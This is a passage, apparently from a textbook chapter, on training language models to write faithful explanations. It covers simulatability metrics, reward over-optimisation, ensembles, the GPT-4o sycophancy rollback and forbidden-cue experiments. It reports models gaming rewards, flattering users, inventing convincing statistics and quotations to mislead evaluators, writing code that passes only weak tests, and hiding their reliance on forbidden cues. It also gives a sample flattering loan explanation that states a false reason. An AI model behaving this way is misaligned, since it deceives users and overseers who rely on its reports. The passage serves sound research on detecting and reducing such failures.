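In the experiments, precision on StrategyQA ranged from 77% to 84% across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the answer made no clear difference. Guessing would be right about half the time on a yes/no question, so these explanations often misled. For example, GPT-4 said that bacon sandwiches are hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it said no. To check the method, the researchers also made a model justify answers it had not chosen,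 and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, or 0.021 by rank). Plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38 between raters, so noise in the ratings can't easily explain a correlation so close to zero. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* concludes that RLHF may not make explanations more precise. This is a reasonable inference, but the study trained no model on human approval. It compared four explanations per question from two related models, and strong optimisation might change plausibility and precision together in ways this comparison could not reveal. Precision and generality were also almost uncorrelated, so rewarding one can't be expected to improve the other.

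A precision score doesn't measure how well the observer would have predicted without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measures accuracy with and without explanations. Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

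Language models acting as observers gained far more from explanations, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Training almost has to use a model as the observer because people are too slow, so the reward could rise a lot while human readers learned very little.

The results also depended on the choice of new questions. Human accuracy rose 6 points on questions that added background facts but fell 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. A developer who trains on simulatability has to choose these questions carefully, because the policy will learn to explain whatever distinctions they contain.

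Long answers need a different test, because nobody can predict a summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small pieces of information and counted how many reappeared in the model's output on a suitable new case. For GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model explained before answering and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For answers to medical questions, it was 0.51 and 0.59. The medical results are less reliable, since only 52 of the 90 new cases were suitable and the automatic splitting was right only 57% of the time.

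The higher scores for summaries also reveal a weakness in the measure. An explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" can score well on both generality and precision, because it applies to almost any article and nearly always holds, but it tells readers little they couldn't have guessed.

### Training directly on prediction

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) turns this kind of test into a reward. Its explainer, OPeX, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. OPeX is rewarded for *recoverability*, meaning how well its explanations reproduce the explained model's predictions on examples already seen, and for simulatability on new inputs. For the loan model, recoverability would cover past decisions, and simulatability would cover decisions on new applications. Recoverability alone would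 be a poor target, because an explanation could achieve it by listing the past decisions.

OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, ahead of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and explanations written by people. Some lead was expected, because OPeX was trained on these two measures and the other explainers were not. The user studies are better evidence. Malladi and Srivastava report that people's classification accuracy was 15% better with OPeX's explanations than with competent baselines, which suggests that the gains reach human readers.

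OPeX optimises agreement with the explained model's behaviour, which the paper calls *behavioural faithfulness*. If low incomes and unfavoured postcodes nearly always occur together in the bank's applications, an explanation that cites income will predict most decisions correctly. A reward based on ordinary applications would then be nearly the same for C and A. Adding applications that differ only in postcode would lower C's reward, but the developers would first have to suspect that postcode affects the decisions.

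### Predicting people's choices

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, apply the same idea to people. In their data, participants choose between options such as $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, writes out its reasoning and then predicts what share of participants will choose each option. The main reward for a valid prediction is

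1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

If 71% of participants choose B and the model predicts 65%, the reward is 0.94. Answers in the right format, with the reasoning first, earn up to 0.5 extra. The reward does not score the reasoning itself. GRPO, with groups of 12 responses, reinforces whatever reasoning came before the better predictions.

After training on about 13,100 problems, the model had a mean squared error of 0.0148 on new ones, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. A model trained by SFT to output the shares without reasoning scored 0.0144, and the difference was not significant. Writing reasons therefore did not improve accuracy, but it did produce text that a psychologist can read. In most of that text, the model computes the average payoff of each option or mentions people's aversion to risk.

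The predictions can be right even if those reasons are wrong. Zhu and colleagues swapped reasoning between the trained and untrained models and had both people and language models assess it, and they conclude that better reasoning contributed to better predictions. This supports a link between the reasoning text and the model's own output, but it doesn't show that participants thought in the same way, because different theories of choice can predict nearly the same shares.

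The other evidence comes from a control experiment in which Zhu and colleagues knew the true reason for each choice. They replaced the human choices with those of a simple rule that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The model's reasoning soon concentrated on average payoffs, so the reward does push the reasons towards the process behind the data. But the model still sometimes cited risk aversion, which played no part in the rule. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the prompt still described the choices as human. A false reason can remain after such training as long as it does little harm to the predictions.

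The method also depends on what the model can already do. The smaller Gemma 2 2B failed to compute average payoffs in its reasoning, and the trained model predicted significantly worse than the SFT versions. Zhu and colleagues doubt that a model trained before psychologists developed prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice, would discover it this way.

They did not compare their reward with RLHF, which would have required experts to judge many explanations, or with RLAIF, which they consider a possible alternative. The experiment therefore does not show whether rewarding predictions produces better explanations than rewarding the approval of experts or AI raters.

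## Over-optimising the reward

A policy can raise its score by writing better explanations, or by writing explanations that the reward model overrates. Early in training it usually does both. Later, the score often keeps rising while the explanations get worse. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, and the *gold reward* is a score that represents what the developers want. *Over-optimisation* means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

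### Why selection favours errors

Suppose the loan model writes 16 equally good explanations, and the reward model scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Best-of-16 returns the explanation with the highest score. Its error averages about 1.8, so it looks much better than the rest although it isn't. The average error of the chosen explanation grows with the number of explanations, reaching about 2.5 with 100.

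If the explanations also differ in quality, part of the search goes into finding better ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

expected gold reward = average gold reward + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V_gold / (V_gold + V_error)

where V is a variance. If the two variances are equal, an explanation that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is error, but the gold reward still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't make the policy worse.

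The gold reward falls only if the relationship between score and quality shifts as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the raters saw. They expect this kind of failure to explain most of the decline. A related problem arises when length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative.

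### The gold reward rises, then falls

Measuring the decline with people would require a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

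Two simple formulas fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Then

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β brings the decline sooner.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope is 1 − 0.5d. It reaches zero at d = 2, so the peak corresponds to a divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 150. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 log d. It reaches zero when log d = 1, so the peak is at d ≈ 2.72, or about 7.4 nats.

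| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | **1.00** | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | **1.36** |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |

The coefficients are invented, so only the shapes of the curves matter. The best-of-n curve falls quickly after its peak and has lost its whole gain by d = 4, while the reinforcement learning curve is still close to its maximum there.

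Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. KL divergence can therefore be used to compare how far two PPO runs went, but not how hard PPO and best-of-16 optimised. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

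Larger reward models delayed and softened the decline, with β changing smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from training, since it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covered only two policy sizes.

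Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty increased the policy's proxy reward at any given divergence, but not its gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, tuning β helps a PPO baseline mainly by changing where it stops.

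Their gold model also labelled with perfect consistency, which people never do. The experiment measures how far the reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people need. If a gold model had learned from applicants who found explanation C convincing, a policy that always writes C would appear as a success on the curve.

### Two budgets

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that separates a budget of K nats of divergence from a budget of M comparisons. In their model, the gold rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy's average gain over the reference model is then at most

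σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The drift budget and the data budget each limit how much a policy can raise its average reward. A policy that drifts by K nats can't raise it by more than σ√(2K), even with access to every gold reward. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of 2pM normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

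For the bank with 5,000 labelled pairs, if p is 0.01, the ceiling is 3.0σ, and drifting beyond log 101 = 4.6 nats cannot raise it. With 50,000 pairs, the useful divergence rises to 6.9 nats and the ceiling to 3.7σ, so ten times as many labels raise the ceiling by only about a fifth. Nobody can measure p for a real bank, so these numbers are less useful than the pattern they illustrate, which is that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. The formula gives a ceiling that levels off, but it does not predict how far the gold reward falls when a policy drifts beyond the useful divergence.

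Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, although they favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The sharply diminishing returns are much better established than the exact formula.

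The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result reflects both more labels and more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and did not train any language model with reinforcement learning. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### DPO has the same problem

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what it could over-optimise. In their 2024 study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC. They used seven values of β for each and GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. With all three methods, the gold reward again rose and then fell as d increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in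 d fitted it about equally well, so the data don't favour either.

When the constraint on drift was weak, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust.

The DPO loss puts no direct limit on responses absent from the preference pairs, as in the earlier example of the irrelevant response D. Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to this missing limit. The problem can arise even when no probability falls to zero. Suppose raters split evenly between explanations A and B, and the reference model writes both equally often. A policy that writes each half the time then has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and something absent from the data the other 98%. In a small artificial task with a single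 preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to responses absent from the data.

The usual training statistics do little to reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's summaries. A researcher who trains a DPO baseline for one full pass over the data and keeps the final checkpoint may therefore be reporting a model that was much better earlier in training.

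### What over-optimised explanations look like

Response length is the easiest symptom of over-optimisation to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the rise in reward came from longer responses. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the SFT model. A study of explanations could easily include this reward as an extra baseline, since a method that can't beat it may only be teaching the model to write more.

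Confidence and flattery also pay. Wang and colleagues include an authoritative tone among the features that policies learn to exploit because they have reliably won approval, and they also describe *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. After too much training, explanation C might become:

> Thank you for such a thoughtful and well-prepared application. Following a comprehensive review of your full financial profile, it is clear that your income does not support a loan of this size. We considered many factors, including your income, your repayments and your monthly budget. Your ambition is admirable, and we are confident that you will succeed in future.

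The explanation now flatters the applicant twice, states a false reason with certainty and makes the same point three times in one sentence. It is nearly four times as long as the original but still doesn't mention the postcode.

Such changes can mislead readers as well as annoy them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried removing the reward for persuasion and rewarding question-answering models only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the explanations were generally unconvincing because the new reward did not depend on their quality, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

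### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this change and others, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI blamed too much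 focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the user results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

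This case is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement, because OpenAI published nothing that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and the account is the company's own. But it shows how a test can miss over-optimisation. OpenAI's user trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating. A bank would make the same mistake if it trained a model on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to check the model's explanations.

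### When a KL penalty cannot help

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty at least limited how far optimisation went. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

Suppose that the chance of the reference model writing a text that scores above t is about 1/t², and that one meaningless explanation scores 1,000 and appears once in a million responses. If training raises its frequency to one in 100, the average reward rises by about 10, although the explanations are no better on average than before. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of responses stay as they were. An explanation that scores 10,000 and appears once in 100 million gives the same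 gain at a frequency of one in 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. Rarer, higher-scoring explanations give the same gain with even less divergence, so for any fixed β, the policy can find some whose gain exceeds the KL penalty.

With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, very high scores are so improbable that reaching them requires too much divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided that the errors are also independent of true quality and that quality itself has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' curves fall instead, so at least one of these assumptions must be false in their setting. Independence is the most likely one, since Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it.

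They examined two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would drift by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about future ones. A bounded reward, such as an AI rater's score from 1 to 10, rules out this failure, though it would still let a policy settle on C.

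### Ensembles of reward models

If each reward model makes different errors, several of them together should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last method penalises responses that the models disagree about.

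Here are invented scores for three explanations, with a multiple of 0.5.

| Explanation | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| A, padded with repetition | −1, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.92 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One reward model overrates the padded version of A so badly that the mean ranks it above plain A. The other two rules rank it below plain A. C ranks first under all three rules because all five models share the same error.

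Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design but made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. Ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n over the average single reward model by up to about 75% with these noisy labels and up to about 30% without noise. Best-of-n never over-optimised under the lowest-score or variance rules, even at n = 12,500, but it did over-optimise under the mean rule when labels were noisy. PPO with an ensemble still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. With a single reward model, it needed a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

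Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using human preferences. They varied the random seed both when pretraining the underlying language model and when fine-tuning it into a reward model. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time, so similarly accurate models could differ greatly in what they rewarded.

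Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used, and both worked better than single reward models. Neither kind eliminated over-optimisation. Summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Every reward model in the ensemble had the same weakness, as with C in the table.

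Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so taking the lowest score could simply pick the model with the lowest constant. They avoid this by pushing the two scores in each training pair to add up to roughly zero. Even so, they found the lowest-score rule worse than the alternatives, whereas it worked well for Coste and colleagues.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers and reports a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes related work that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. However, output layers that share one network probably share most of its errors.

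### Length corrections, fresh labels and early stopping

Correcting for length removes only one symptom of over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the model still over-optimised, and the correction may have made the problem worse. The corrected model also did worse than standard training when the policy stayed close to the reference model. A policy that can't gain reward from length can still gain it from confidence, flattery or some other feature that nobody thought to correct. *InfoRM* (2024) tries a broader correction, training the reward model to discard information that is irrelevant to people's preferences. In the loan example, people's preferences put C ahead, so this filter would probably not remove its advantage.

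Developers can address the cause more directly by collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model and continuing to train the policy. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. In the worked example, splitting the distance of 2.72 into two rounds adds 0.94 to the peak of 1.36. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail when rounds become very short.

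In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea over four rounds, again with a gold reward model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation generally decreased, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. For explanations, new labels help only with errors that raters can recognise, because raters who prefer C in the first round will probably still prefer it in the fourth.

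Developers can also treat the peak as a target, as in a constrained version of PPO from 2023 described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They first train without a KL penalty and note the proxy reward at which the gold reward starts to fall. They then train a policy to reach that proxy reward while drifting as little as possible. Like ordinary early stopping, this requires a gold measure to find the peak. *InfoRM* instead offers an indicator based on signs of over-optimisation inside the reward model, and reports that it works on a wide range of datasets.

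A bank can build a better measure for its own case by changing the income or postcode on a set of applications, rerunning the loan model, and checking how well the explanations predict the new decisions. It could save checkpoints throughout training and keep the one that does best on this measure, even if a later one has a higher reward. It should choose baseline checkpoints the same way, including early ones, since a DPO model may peak in the first quarter of its first pass through the training data. The final comparison should use different applications, so that choosing checkpoints doesn't turn the test into another proxy.

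## Rewards that see the text but not the decision process

A reward model's only inputs are a prompt and a response. For the refused loan, these are the application, the refusal and the explanation. Suppose two versions of the loan model refuse the same applicant and both write explanation C, but one based its decision on income and the other on the postcode. C is true only of the version that used income, yet any reward model gives both the same score because the text is the same. A human rater who sees only the text can't tell them apart either.

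### Why better labels are not enough

Suppose the bank had perfect labels. For every pair of explanations, an engineer changes the postcode, reruns the loan model and marks the true explanation as preferred. A reward model trained on these labels still takes only text as input, so it can learn at most how often an explanation like C has been true for applications like this one. If low income was the real reason in 90% of the labelled cases that cited it, C will also score well in the 10% where it wasn't.

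Policy training makes this worse, because it can change how the model decides as well as how it explains. The model may start relying more on postcodes while still citing income. Fewer of its explanations would then be true, but their scores would stay the same because the labels describe an earlier version of the model.

The problem is hardest when one model both decides and explains. Perfect labels would help more if the bank froze the loan model and trained a separate model to explain it, because the reward model could then learn that the loan model refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and score C lower.

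A reward can also favour C because C leaves out a broken rule. Suppose the prompt tells the loan model not to consider postcodes. Explanation A now shows that the model broke a rule, and a reward model that rewards obedience will mark it down. The model broke the same rule in the decision C explains, but C doesn't mention this, so its score doesn't drop.

### Forbidden cues

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks around this conflict. In Math Book, a language model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution to that problem, but tells the model not to use the book's solutions. In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The prompt mentions the occupation but tells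 the model not to rely on stereotypes about it. In both tasks, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

To test whether the model used the forbidden cue, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Before they applied any reward model, Llama 3.1 8B solved 74.8% of the algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. The model was clearly using the solution, but it mentioned doing so in only 1.6% of its responses.

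They then tested how a reward model scores answers that admit using the book. For each of 200 problems, a larger language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer with the admission, and a correct answer without it. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored both kinds of correct answer above the wrong one. It marked down answers with the admission when the prompt contained the instruction, but without the instruction both kinds of correct answer scored highly. The reward model was right to penalise disobedience, but it could only penalise disobedience that appeared in the text.

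Choosing the best of 16 responses with this reward model had the following effects.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: mentions using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answer, occupation in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotyped answer, occupation removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
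| BiasQA: mentions relying on the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Accuracy rose by 18.4 points with the solution in the prompt but by 22.2 points without it, so most of the improvement could come from picking better mathematics. Admissions also fell only slightly, from about seven responses to four in a test set of 254. The BiasQA result is much clearer. Stereotyped answers rose by 15.7 points when the prompt included the occupation and by only 2.4 when it did not, while admissions rose by 7 points.

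Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model with DPO. The reward model ranked ten responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a preference pair. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer followed the cue, the explanation didn't mention it, and removing the cue changed the answer. On BiasQA, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with the 27-billion-parameter reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same developer, it was 13.2%.

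On Math Book, the share rose slightly with both reward models, from 24.8% to 27.2% and 25.7%. These figures come from a single response in which the model always picks its most probable next token. When the researchers took the majority answer of 16 sampled responses, the share rose from 27.2% to about 34% with both reward models. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but how much depends on the task and the reward model. A baseline that uses one downloaded reward model may look much better or worse than it would with another.

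### People with the evidence in front of them

The same kind of text can mislead human evaluators even when they have the facts to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program on their own tests.

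The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed two simple tests, a rule that imitates how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
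|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before training. With the first reward in the table, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's reading answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

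The trained models had become better at appearing correct. In the reading task, they invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and they stopped contradicting themselves within an argument. Their programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators tended to write. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

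In the appendix test that rewarded only correctness, the arguments in the reading task were unconvincing, but evaluators approved far fewer additional wrong outputs than they had with the imperfect rewards. In programming, where only programs that passed every test earned the reward, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The difference makes sense, because the reward depends on the program itself but not on the argument written alongside an answer. Rewarding a loan model only for correct decisions would likewise remove the pressure to write C, without giving the model a reason to write A.

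These evaluators worked under time limits and judged small models, so the rates may not apply to experts who have several hours. Raters of loan explanations, however, have no passage to check the explanations against.

### Adding evidence to the reward model's input

To address this, Ferreira and colleagues give the reward model information about the cue's effect. They rerun the prompt without the cue, and if the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response, written in the model's voice, saying that it used the cue. The reward model then scores the edited response. It needs no retraining because it already gives lower scores to responses that acknowledge using a cue.

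They tried a loose rule, which adds the sentence whenever the answer changes, and a strict rule, which adds it only when the answer matches the cue with the cue present and no longer matches when the cue is removed. The strict rule is more precise, but it requires knowing which answer the cue points to.

For the refused loan, the bank would rerun the application with another postcode, see the decision change, and add "I acknowledge that I used the postcode" to A, B and C alike. C no longer benefits from omitting the postcode, but A gets no credit for disclosing it. The reward now discourages using the postcode, whatever the explanation contains. If every sampled response refuses the loan because of the postcode, the bank adds the sentence to all of them, and C may still score highest.

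With best-of-16 and the larger reward model, the strict rule closed 41% of the gap between answers with and without the cue on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA. The loose rule closed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response made little difference, so the benefit depends on adding it to the right ones. The next table gives the share of unfaithful explanations after DPO.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
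|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 27-billion reward model, no added sentence | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| 27-billion reward model, loose rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| 27-billion reward model, strict rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| 8-billion reward model, no added sentence | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| 8-billion reward model, loose rule | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| 8-billion reward model, strict rule | 22.8% | 7.4% |

The remedy worked well on BiasQA but had little effect on Math Book. One likely reason is that the reward model scored correct answers with an admission above wrong answers without one, so a copied solution could still score higher than an honest mistake.

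The test for reliance is also noisy because Ferreira and colleagues compare each response with only one sampled response to the altered prompt. Without the solution, about 44% of Llama 3.1 8B's single attempts are wrong, so an honest correct answer can be labeled with a false admission of reliance. Some of the fall in accuracy that counts as closing the gap may come from rejecting these honest answers.

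The researchers also had to know which cue to remove. They call the need for good altered prompts a core challenge, and they tested only two controlled tasks. On a set of software questions in the same format, the remedy reduced the Math Book models' reliance on the solutions in five of eight comparisons, by at most 2.8 points.

### Rewarding disclosure

Developers can reward a model for admitting that a cue affected its answer, instead of discouraging it from using the cue. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When they insert "secretly", the model says that Jordan wants to take credit. The model then explains its answer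 to the edited question. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

The metric is the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions insertions at random scores about zero.

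Training with GRPO on randomly inserted words raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. When the insertion was a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, the reported scores were 0.664 and 0.607. Cheah and colleagues give the same two numbers for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying error. That experiment used SFT to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this but still didn't mention the insertion when asked to explain themselves.

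These gains are hard to interpret. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered only once, before training, and they acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions drifted towards those labels. Their detector looks for the inserted word and its variants, so it would also count a sentence denying that the word had any effect as disclosure. Learning to disclose one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. The best transfer, from random words to hints, was a correlation of 0.178, and only for Llama.

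The reward also checks only one factor at a time. If that factor is the postcode, an explanation that cites both the postcode and an invented problem with the applicant's income would still receive the full reward.

Labels based on a model's own behaviour can also help without reinforcement learning. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of an input in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction, then used SFT to train the model to build its explanation around that word. Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. For a 13-billion-parameter model judging the sentiment of short texts, removing the word it named changed its prediction 25.5% of the time, up from 14.0%, so most of its explanations still failed the test.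 Training it on the correct sentiment labels instead made almost no difference.

### Planted hints and general questions

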